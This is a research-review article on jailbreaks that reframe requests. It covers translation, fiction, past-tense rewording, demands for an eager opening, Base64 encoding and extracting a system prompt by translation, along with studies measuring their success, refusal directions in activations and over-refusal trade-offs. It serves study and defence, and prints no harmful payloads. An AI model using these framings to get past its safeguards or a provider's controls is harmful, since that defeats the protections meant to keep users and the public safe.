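# Jailbreaks by task framing: how reworded requests get past the refusals of instruction-tuned language models

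## How models are trained to refuse, and what counts as reframing

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models for tasks such as writing, translation and programming, and train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks use strings of gibberish or ciphers. Others are ordinary, well-written requests that ask for the forbidden content as part of a different task, such as translating a text, writing a scene in a story or filling in a form. A model that refuses to provide some content can still provide it when the task is described differently.

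### Three stages of training

Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, most of it from the internet, adjusting the model's parameters until it predicts the next piece of text well. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user wants. Given a question, it may respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. It also retains much of what the text contained, from chemistry to passages of novels. Later training changes when the model outputs this material but mostly does not remove it, so a jailbreak can still draw it out.

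Instruction tuning then turns the text predictor into a model that carries out the task a user states. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. OpenAI first trained the model on ideal answers written by people. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to produce answers that the second one scored highly. Human judges preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

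Refusal training uses the same methods with different examples. Raters, or another AI model in their place, reward the model for declining malicious requests, and some developers also train it to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. According to *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of national-security risks, the intended response is a short apology or a harmless remark on why the request could cause damage. The model learns which requests to decline from examples, not from a rule that software enforces, so it has to apply what it learned to new wordings. This allows two weaknesses, which researchers call mismatched generalization (the examples did not cover this kind of input) and competing objectives (obeying conflicts with refusing, and the prompt pushes the model towards obeying).

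### The layers of a deployed system

The company running a service usually gives the model a system prompt, a block of hidden instructions about what the model is for and what it should avoid. The US standards institute NIST (2025) identifies a structural weakness in this setup in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The model receives instructions and data through the same channel, and the hidden instructions typically come before the user's message in one stream of text. An instruction to keep something secret can therefore influence the model's response but cannot guarantee secrecy.

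The next layer is the model itself, with its refusal training. Around it, many providers run classifiers, separate models that screen prompts, answers or both and can block them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, recommend screening the model's intermediate reasoning too. The last layer is account enforcement, in which the provider monitors use over time and can restrict or close an account whose requests form a worrying pattern, even if each request passed on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses the term defence-in-depth for combining layers so that one may catch what another misses. Three months after that update, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credited developers with progress but found that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

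How to interpret a refusal depends on which of these layers a test covers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and run it without a classifier or an account that could be closed. A company's own service uses all the layers, so a refusal there may come from the classifier. Protection also varies widely between companies. When Timm and colleagues tested four flagship models in July 2026, the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak differed by more than a hundredfold, and they found none for two of the models.

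### One recipe, many requests

Suppose a restaurant runs a chat assistant whose system prompt contains the recipe for the house sauce, along with an order never to reveal it. A customer asks for the recipe and the assistant declines. The customer then asks for a French translation of the assistant's instructions. If the French text includes the recipe, the customer has what the first request sought. The recipe is the payload, the harmful or protected content, and it is the same in both requests. What changed is the task framing, the kind of task the request appears to be: first a question about a sauce, then a translation. Applied to the sauce, the main kinds of framing look like this:

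| Kind of framing | What the request appears to be | The sauce recipe under that framing |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical rewording | A question in another tense or person | How the kitchen used to make the sauce |
| Text processing | Translating, summarising or correcting a text | The assistant's instructions in French |
| Fixed formats | Completing a table, a form or computer code | A shopping list with the quantities left blank |
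| Fiction and roles | Writing a scene or playing a character | A retiring chef teaches an apprentice |
| Claimed purpose | Work with a legitimate reason behind it | A check for allergens |
| Decomposition | Several small, harmless questions | One ingredient at a time |

Real jailbreaks often combine these framings. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy that sorts prompt-based jailbreaks into seven families, groups role play, fiction and reassuring contexts in one family and lists role play among the most common ingredients. Decomposition differs from the other framings because no single request contains the full harmful task, and the user has to assemble the answers afterwards. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, describes a similar technique in which the user moves a conversation towards the goal in small, innocent-looking steps.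 GAO says misuse in general is possible because generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the split between payload and framing. It defines a prompt X as a function of a goal G and a framing F, written X = S(G, F). The goal determines the model's potential gain from carrying out the task (r) and the penalty it risks (b). The framing determines the weight given to each consideration, ω(F). The model complies when the weighted sum ω(F) · (r − b) exceeds a threshold U.

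Invented numbers for the sauce example illustrate the mechanism. Suppose helpfulness counts +1, the breach of secrecy counts −2, and the model complies when the weighted sum is above zero. A blunt request gives each consideration a weight of 0.5, so the sum is −0.5 and the model refuses. A translation request draws attention to the language task, which shifts the weights to 0.9 and 0.1. The sum is now 0.7, so the model complies, even though the values of +1 and −2 haven't changed. Farzam and colleagues take this idea from research on human judgement, where people choose differently when given a 90% survival rate than when given a 10% death rate, although both describe the same facts. The formula is an assumption about how models decide and does not measure anything inside one. The researchers also accept that goal and framing are not fully separable, because some goals make no sense inside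 some framings.

Reframing differs from three other ways of defeating a safeguard. Some attacks add or scramble characters, often using an automated search for a string that works. A filter can look for such strings because they are conspicuous, but a fluent request for a short story contains nothing unusual to detect. Ciphers are a borderline case because encoding a request changes its spelling, but asking the model to decode something is also a text-processing task. What NIST calls indirect prompt injection involves a different attacker. Someone plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read, and the user may be the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the one trying to get around the safeguards. The third way is retraining. Someone who controls a model's parameters can train the refusals away and then doesn't need clever phrasing, whereas reframing requires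 only the ability to send messages.

### Measuring success

Experimenters test a framing on a set of requests that the model should refuse. A human or automated grader judges whether each answer delivered the prohibited content, and the attack success rate is the share of requests whose answers the grader judged to have done so. Researchers call a method that succeeds across many different harmful requests a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues set the threshold at a success rate above 75% within at least one area of risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

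This fraction also depends on the number of attempts, because many experimenters count a request as a success if any one of several answers passes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A method that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. The security company Gray Swan avoids this ambiguity in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by publishing the chance of a break within one attempt. In November 2026, its figures for chemical-weapons requests were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker who keeps trying has a better chance than those figures suggest, though how much better depends on whether repeated attempts are independent.

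The grader can distort the result far more. Early experimenters often searched each answer for stock apologies and counted every answer without one as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated an attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic, which had been reported to jailbreak GPT-4 in 43% of cases. When they read the full answers, they found them mostly vacuous or incoherent.

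Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 requests in six categories of harm, together with an automated grader. They chose requests that the major providers' models refused and whose answers a person could check. The grader first marks whether the model refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

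where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer with nothing in it. An answer with full marks for specificity and a middling 3 for conviction scores 0.75.

Souly and colleagues had five people label each of 1,361 answers and compared nine automated graders against the median labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the grader that searched for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 higher than the human labelers on average, while the StrongREJECT grader scored them 0.01 higher. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search's ranking of the jailbreak methods correlated negatively with the human ranking. Most of the 37 jailbreaks did poorly, but an attacker who could pick the best one for each request would have scored close to the maximum on all three models in the main test.

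Translation shows why the problem is especially acute for reframed requests. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into four little-used languages and gave them to three small open-weight models. A phrase search put the success rate at 96.0%, while a grader following StrongREJECT's instructions put it at 2.7%. The disagreement alone doesn't show which score is wrong, but the researchers also read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English. In those answers, the model treated translation as the whole task and neither refused the harmful request nor helped with it.

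Better graders still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six graders on two sets of answers labeled by humans. On the first set, JADES, a newer grader that breaks each request into weighted sub-questions, was the most accurate at 92.3%, and StrongREJECT was second at 89.5%. The makers of JADES built that set, which could have favored their grader, but JADES also ranked first on the second set, which a rival team built. Both sets are only in English, so the results don't show how well these graders judge the translated answers that caused the problems described above.

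A low attack success rate can also come from a model that refuses too much. For this reason, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a safety index in December 2026 that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones on the same subjects, giving refusals more weight. If the index counted only refusals, a model that declined everything would rank first. Tests for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, usually use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The 450 prompts on Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, for example, include both requests that only sound dangerous and similar ones that are dangerous.

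### The jailbreak tax

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks caused many empty answers by making the model worse at the task. They tested the same jailbreaks on a model without refusal training, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions, so that willingness to answer would not affect the results. The methods that best overcame refusals tended to produce worse answers.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named this effect and tested it more cleanly. Because it takes an expert to judge the quality of instructions for a weapon, they taught models to refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, and then jailbroke them. The tax is the fraction of the original accuracy that is lost, counting only the questions the model agreed to answer. A method in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request reduced accuracy in mathematics by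 up to 92%, while filling the prompt with examples of compliance barely reduced it. For a model that began at 94% accuracy on school-level problems, a 92% tax leaves fewer than one answer in ten correct. Yet Souly and colleagues had ranked the same rewriting method among the most effective they tested. The most likely explanation is that their requests could lose some detail without much effect on the result, whereas changing one number in an arithmetic problem changes its answer.

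Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken. A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that larger models lost clearly less. They worked at Anthropic and tested 28 jailbreaks on the company's own models, using five sets of science questions. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. The studies' designs differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates instead of a rewriting model, and they reported the best of ten prompting strategies for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would. Most of their 28 methods were ciphers, which weaker models often failed to decode. With role play and other methods without ciphers, every model above Haiku lost less than a tenth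 of its accuracy.

For plain reframing, the jailbreak tax (the performance a model loses when jailbroken) offers little protection on capable models, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it when arguing that a system is safe. Longer tasks may be an exception. In a preliminary trial on a multi-step task, a subset of the jailbreaks cut performance by 40% on average in a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful.

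## Why refusals fail: the 2023 experiments and the past-tense test

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users were sharing jailbreaks on social media, and developers began training their models against the ones that spread. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, argued that this would not be enough, because the failures follow from how developers train models. They proposed two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Later researchers have kept both terms, partly because the two hypotheses predict that different prompts will work.

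### Two hypotheses and what they predict

Developers train one model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. These goals are usually compatible. A jailbreak that exploits competing objectives adds an instruction that looks harmless but is hard to obey while refusing. Suppose the customer in the restaurant example tells the assistant to open its reply with a cheerful promise to help, and then asks for the sauce recipe. Training has penalized the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it writes the promise. Text in which someone promises help and immediately declines is rare on the web, so pretraining favors continuing with the recipe. If competing objectives explain the jailbreak, it should stop working when the attacker swaps the added instruction for a similar one that leaves room to refuse.

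Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining draws on far more varied text than refusal training does, so a model can handle many kinds of input on which it never practiced refusing. The model answers requests in these forms helpfully because they resemble nothing in the refusal examples. The hypothesis predicts that jailbreaks will succeed when the input is far from those examples but within the model's abilities. A model too weak to understand the input should neither refuse nor help. Adding refusals of the missing kind to the training data should make the model refuse these requests.

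Developers can fix a gap in coverage by adding more training examples, at least for inputs similar to those examples. A conflict between objectives is harder to remove because developers want the model to keep both.

### The tests on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3

Wei and colleagues tested the leading models of spring 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, along with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. All three are now obsolete, so their scores matter only as evidence about the hypotheses.

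The main test set had 32 harmful requests. Half came from OpenAI's own evaluation of GPT-4 and half from Anthropic's records of people deliberately trying to provoke bad answers. The companies had used such examples to guide their safety training, which should have made these requests hard to unlock. For a second set, GPT-4 wrote 317 more requests, all of which both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 declined when asked directly. The researchers did not look at this set until they had collected the answers. They compared 30 ways of presenting a request, including leaving it unchanged, and labeled every answer by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The most informative results are those that pair a jailbreak with a control:

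| How the request was presented | Hypothesis it tests | On-topic answers, GPT-4 | On-topic answers, Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Control | 3% | 0% |
| With a demand to open on an eager phrase | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| With a demand to open on a plain greeting | Control | 6% | 0% |
| With rules against the usual wording of refusals | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| With the same rules reversed | Control | 0% | 0% |
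| Encoded in Base64, with an encoded answer | Mismatched generalization | 34% | 38% |
| Strongest combination of methods | Both | 94% | 81% |

To break a refusal, an added instruction had to interfere with refusing, as the competing-objectives explanation predicts. Being unusual was not enough. The test used only 32 requests, so the differences are small in absolute terms. On GPT-4, the eager phrase got seven requests past refusal and the plain greeting got two, a difference that could be chance. The rules against refusal wording got eight past and their reversal got none, which is harder to attribute to chance.

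One test of mismatched generalization used requests written in Base64, a standard way of encoding computer data as letters and digits. Large models learn to read Base64 during pretraining, but the examples used to train refusals probably did not include it. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read it reliably, and gave unclear answers to 91% of the encoded requests and on-topic answers to 3%, as the hypothesis predicts for a model that lacks the ability.

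The strongest combination also worked on GPT-4 for 93% of the 317 new requests and on Claude for 87%. For each of the original 32 requests, at least one method succeeded on each model. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play jailbreak, including one that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the requests, and there was evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. That training was too broad, because Claude also refused a harmless test request in the same role-play form, and it gave no protection against the other framings.

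Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. Souly and colleagues later found that many jailbroken answers were empty, so the 2023 rates measure how often refusals failed and probably overstate how much help an attacker got.

### Scale and safeguards

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve either problem. On competing objectives, they pointed to the formula OpenAI had published for training InstructGPT, which rewards a model for maximizing roughly this sum:

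reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

The reward comes from human preferences, and β and γ set the weight of the other two terms, which keep the model's output close to ordinary text. When a refusal would be very improbable text, it scores poorly on both of those terms, and making the network larger does not remove this trade-off. The argument depends on GPT-4's training having resembled InstructGPT's, which outsiders could not check. The researchers acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

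Wei et al. (2023) expected scale to worsen mismatched generalization, because each new ability gives attackers another way to present a request. GPT-4 could follow instructions in Base64 but usually garbled ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, and they suggested that a successor might manage that too. They concluded that models need "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a small filter that cannot read Base64 will let an encoded request through to a large model that can.

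Later results support their expectation about abilities. Zhu and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 decodes several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 cannot. *JailMeter* (2026), a comparison of 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, found that small models are sometimes harder to jailbreak because they lose track of complicated instructions. But the jailbreaks in that comparison generally succeeded less often on newer models, so developers have made progress that increasing model size alone would not have produced.

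That progress seems to depend on how much work a developer puts in. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that models' scores on capability tests accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributed the gains to engineering effort, which for some models raised the time needed to find a jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The 2026 tests by Timm and colleagues fit this account. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four were flagship models, so a difference in capability is unlikely to explain the gap.

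### Taking the stated task at face value

Instruction tuning contributes to both kinds of failure. When a user requests a translation, raters usually prefer a response that provides it to one that asks what it is for. Over many thousands of comparisons, this preference rewards a model for accepting a task as the user states it.

This focus on the task also appears without an attacker. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemini stuck to a code-analysis task and ignored signs that the user might be in distress. The paper reports that models commonly become very task-focused in coding contexts, and it traces such failures to behavior that would be fine elsewhere. The required answer format can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that demanding a single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question weakened refusal in two open-weight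 models with about 8 billion parameters each.

Requests to summarize, translate or format a harmful text rely on the same habit. Developers cannot simply train it away, because an assistant that questioned every task would be of little use. Some therefore try to check a request's purpose before the model answers.

Either hypothesis could explain why a model takes the stated task at face value. The model may detect the harm and do the task anyway because its objectives compete, or the stated task may keep it from detecting the harm, which would mean the refusal training failed to generalize. The answer looks the same in both cases, so an experimenter has to vary the training or look inside the model to tell them apart.

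### The past-tense test

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested a very small change of framing. They took 100 harmful requests from ten categories and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each as a question about how people did the thing in the past. They generated 20 rewordings of each request and counted the request as jailbroken if at least one drew a harmful answer. GPT-4 was the main grader, and the open-weight model Llama-3 70B and a rule-based check also graded the answers.

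GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, complied with 1% of the direct requests. With 20 past-tense attempts per request, the figure rose to 88%, or 65% with the Llama grader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53%. Llama-3 8B, which had a system prompt that stressed safety, went from 0% to 27%. R2D2, which had been trained to resist gibberish suffixes, went from 23% to 98%, so that training did little against past-tense requests.

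Andriushchenko and Flammarion then repeated the test in the future tense. The success rate was 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If any departure from the usual phrasing were enough, the past and future tenses should have worked about equally well. They suggested that refusal training may include more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent.

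To test coverage directly, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed these with ordinary conversations in different proportions and tested the resulting models on the other 50 requests. They also measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Refusals as a share of the added training data | Past-tense success within 20 attempts | Refusal of harmless requests |
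|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked on requests that were not in the training data, which strongly supports the mismatched generalization explanation. But the first training mixture to bring the attack's success rate to zero also made the model refuse more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more data to improve the balance. Some of the difficulty may be inherent, though, because many questions about how people once did dangerous things really are about history.

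Andriushchenko and Flammarion found it odd that rewording a request in the past tense could get past refusals when translating it often doesn't. Other researchers had found that refusals learned in English carry over to other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's suggested explanation, which they did not test, was that a model represents the same idea similarly in every language but has to represent past and present differently because they differ in meaning.

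Coverage does not explain all the results. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, still complied with 84% (o1-mini) and 78% (o1-preview) of the requests. In successful jailbreaks, the summary of the model's reasoning included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question concerned the past. Those failures came from how the model weighed the harm, which is closer to competing objectives. The o1 models' answers also tended to be less specific than those of earlier models. A separate input filter blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones, so it had much the same weakness as the models, the kind of failure Wei and colleagues had warned about. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reported that past-tense rewording can also bypass the safeguards of image generators.

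Fixes for one jailbreak often don't work on others. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI agents that searched for better safety training for Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model. In one experiment, three teams of agents each received scores from only one jailbreak benchmark. Together they trained and scored 453 methods, but almost none of the improvement carried over to other benchmarks. Using a single benchmark also rewarded methods that just made the model refuse more. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested mismatched generalization on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and found that combining framings raised the success rate from 14.3% to 71.4%. They tested only seven categories of harm.

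### What repeated attempts add

The 88% attack success rate on GPT-4o reflects both the change of tense and the 20 attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A framing that succeeds on only 10% of attempts could therefore have reached about 88% over 20 attempts (1 − 0.9^20).

With GPT-4o, 57% of the past-tense requests succeeded on the first attempt. This is the fairer figure to compare with the 1% for direct requests, and it shows that the tense itself had a large effect. The simple formula does not fit the results. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, three attempts would have reached 92% and 20 almost 100%, but the measured rate began to level off after about ten attempts.

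The formula fails because requests differ. Some give way almost every time and others hardly ever. If request i has its own probability p_i, the expected success rate over N requests is

(1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^K]

Suppose 10 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 90 never do. The success rate is then 10% after one attempt and 10% after 20. If every request has a 10% chance on each attempt, the rate rises to 88% after 20. So for a given average chance per attempt, the simple formula, which treats all requests as equally likely to succeed, gives an upper limit. The true rate depends on how much the chances vary between requests.

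Low success rates per attempt on recent models call for the same caution. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that single persuasion attempts succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Over 20 attempts of equal difficulty, the chance of at least one success is at most about 8%, 46% and 80%, respectively. The three models did not all face the same attempts, but the results give no reason to assume that a newer version is safer.

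How much an attacker gains from repeated attempts depends on the method. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared success rates for one attempt and for many. On Claude Sonnet 4, the success rate of an adaptive attack rose from 12% to 44%, while that of an attack that appends a computed string of characters rose only from 1.3% to 2%. Repetition can also work without reframing. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each harmful request without changing the request. Every request counted as jailbroken under a search for refusal phrases, and half did under a stricter grader.

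### A direction for refusal

Wei and colleagues could observe only prompts and answers. With open-weight models, researchers can also study activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a long list of these numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept often corresponds to a particular direction.

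Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests, averaged them over harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

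They could then add the direction to the model's activations or remove it, leaving the rest of each activation unchanged. In two dimensions, for example, if r points along the first axis, removing it turns the activation (3, 4) into (0, 4). Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly stopped refusing when the direction was removed. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests as well, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

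Removing the refusal direction barely changed the models' scores on most tests of general ability. Refusal thus appears to be a small addition to a model that can still do the forbidden task, as both hypotheses assume. The finding does not favor either hypothesis, because the direction could be weakly active if the model missed the harm or if something outweighed it. In one small model, Arditi and colleagues found that a gibberish suffix suppressed the direction by drawing the network's attention away from the request. They studied a single suffix and cautioned that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

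Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of directions, rather than a single one, can control refusal, according to the summary in *Minionese* (2026). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks the model cannot do, and found a distinct direction for each. But steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, so in practice they behave like one control.

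### The first few words of the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at where in an answer safety training takes effect. Given 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama-2 7B began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock refusal phrases. The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Changing the first few words of an answer can therefore achieve much of what safety training does.

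Probability shows why this is fragile. The chance that a model writes a harmful answer is

P(whole answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training cuts the chance of a harmful opening from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the chance of the rest following that opening at 0.9. The chance of a full harmful answer falls from 0.45 to 0.0009, and the model looks safe in tests. But if a prompt gets the harmful opening into the answer, the chance of the rest is still 0.9. In the actual experiment, the Llama-2 chat model completed 42.1% of harmful answers when given the first five tokens, and 57.0% when given the first 40.

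Ordinary training rarely teaches a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that consistently opens with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would follow one.

These results support the competing-objectives explanation, since they show the mechanism Wei and colleagues proposed for their eager-phrase jailbreak. Once an answer has begun, the pull towards natural-sounding text works against refusing. However, Qi and colleagues' repair also suggests a gap in the training's coverage. They continued training the model on 256 harmful requests, often paired with an answer that starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. The attack success rate after a five-token harmful opening fell from 42.1% to 2.8%,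 and the model's general usefulness barely dropped. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly extended the effect of safety training further into the answer by changing the order of the training examples. Across three models, its method suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens almost three times as strongly as standard training did.

Opening words can cause over-refusal too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes models trained on safety examples that explained why a request was a problem. When the researchers put the same friendly, neutral phrase at the start of every explanation, the models refused more harmless requests. The models had apparently learned to associate the phrase with refusing.

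### When a model registers harm and still answers

To separate the hypotheses, researchers need to know whether a jailbroken model represents the request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures this by reading a model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the standard formatting that follows it. Activations at the first token cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, and those at the second cluster by whether the model is about to refuse. This let the researchers extract a direction for harmfulness that differs from the one for refusal.

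Pushing a model's activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not prove that the directions differ. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test that could. The researchers followed a harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". One reader objected that answering "No" is still answering, and that a model that truly refused would decline to answer the question. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work more shallowly, by directly producing words that models use to refuse.

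For some jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal dropped while the harmfulness signal stayed high. The model internally represented the request as harmful but answered anyway, as the competing-objectives explanation predicts. The team used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, which in one model was right 75% of the time on requests disguised with persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier. The detector comes close to the parity between safety and capability that Wei and colleagues called for, because it uses the abilities of the model it protects.

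*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of framings. It measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1 8B during successful jailbreaks. A persona framing suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal active, which fits competing objectives. Hiding the request in computer code suppressed both signals, making the prompt look much like a harmless one, as mismatched generalization predicts. When another model had reworded the request, the harmfulness signal was suppressed, which again suggests a gap in safety training's coverage. But the refusal signal was active and the model still answered, which is hard to explain if the refusal direction alone determines whether a model refuses. None of the three methods changed the request's tense, so the measurements don't show whether a past-tense question keeps a model from detecting the harm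 or leads it to answer despite detecting it.

In all three cases, signs of harm returned once the model was writing its answer, though more weakly for the code framing. By then the model had already started to comply, and it continued. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that a model's internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer. Inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn makes this signal much easier to read.

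Chua and colleagues used these findings to train models so that the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together, both when the model reads a request and when it writes the answer. The model can then still refuse if harm becomes apparent only halfway through its answer. Across four kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 for Llama-3.1 8B and 4.75 for Qwen-2.5 7B, and both models refused fewer harmless requests than before.

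## Harmful text submitted for summarising, translating or formatting

Most tests of refusal use questions. But people also paste whole documents into a chat and ask for a summary, translation or tidier layout, and some of those documents contain things the model would refuse to write. Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied these routine natural language processing (NLP) tasks in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* and found that a model's willingness to handle such a document varied greatly with the task.

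### The same documents under eight instructions

To get texts that a safety-trained model would normally decline to produce, Fu and colleagues ran an automated jailbreak on two small open-weight models, using about 500 harmful requests. After removing answers that were repetitive or not in English, they had 6,985 documents. They gave these to two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models with one of seven standard task instructions, or with no instruction, and counted how often the models went ahead instead of refusing.

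| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B, with a summary request first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | 26.0% | 28.5% | 28.1% |
| Judging whether the tone is positive or negative | 18.9% | 19.7% | 75.2% |
| Correcting capital letters | 16.1% | 22.0% | 27.9% |
| Answering a question about the text | 12.8% | 11.3% | 26.1% |
| Choosing a topic label | 12.7% | 16.6% | 26.7% |
| No instruction | 11.6% | 11.2% | 13.3% |
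| Predicting the next sentence | 8.7% | 15.7% | 12.9% |
| Translating into Chinese | 7.7% | 10.5% | 29.2% |

The smaller model summarized harmful documents more than three times as often as it translated the same documents, so the difference came from the task. The harmfulness of the output does not explain it. Summaries, translations and copies with corrected capitalization all keep much of the original, and an automated scorer rated them the most harmful outputs. Yet the models were most reluctant to translate and comparatively willing to do the other two tasks. Fu and colleagues searched for refusal phrases, which is an unreliable method, but when they read a selection of outputs, they found that the models had mostly followed the instruction.

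Asking for a summary first also weakened later refusals, as the last column shows, and a small trial on GPT-4 showed a similar pattern. Llama 2 7B translated 2.3% of the 1,000 documents that scored as most toxic with no earlier task, 36.7% after two earlier tasks on the same document, and 43.9% after the same two tasks on a harmless one. Having already complied in the conversation seems to have mattered more than what the earlier text contained.

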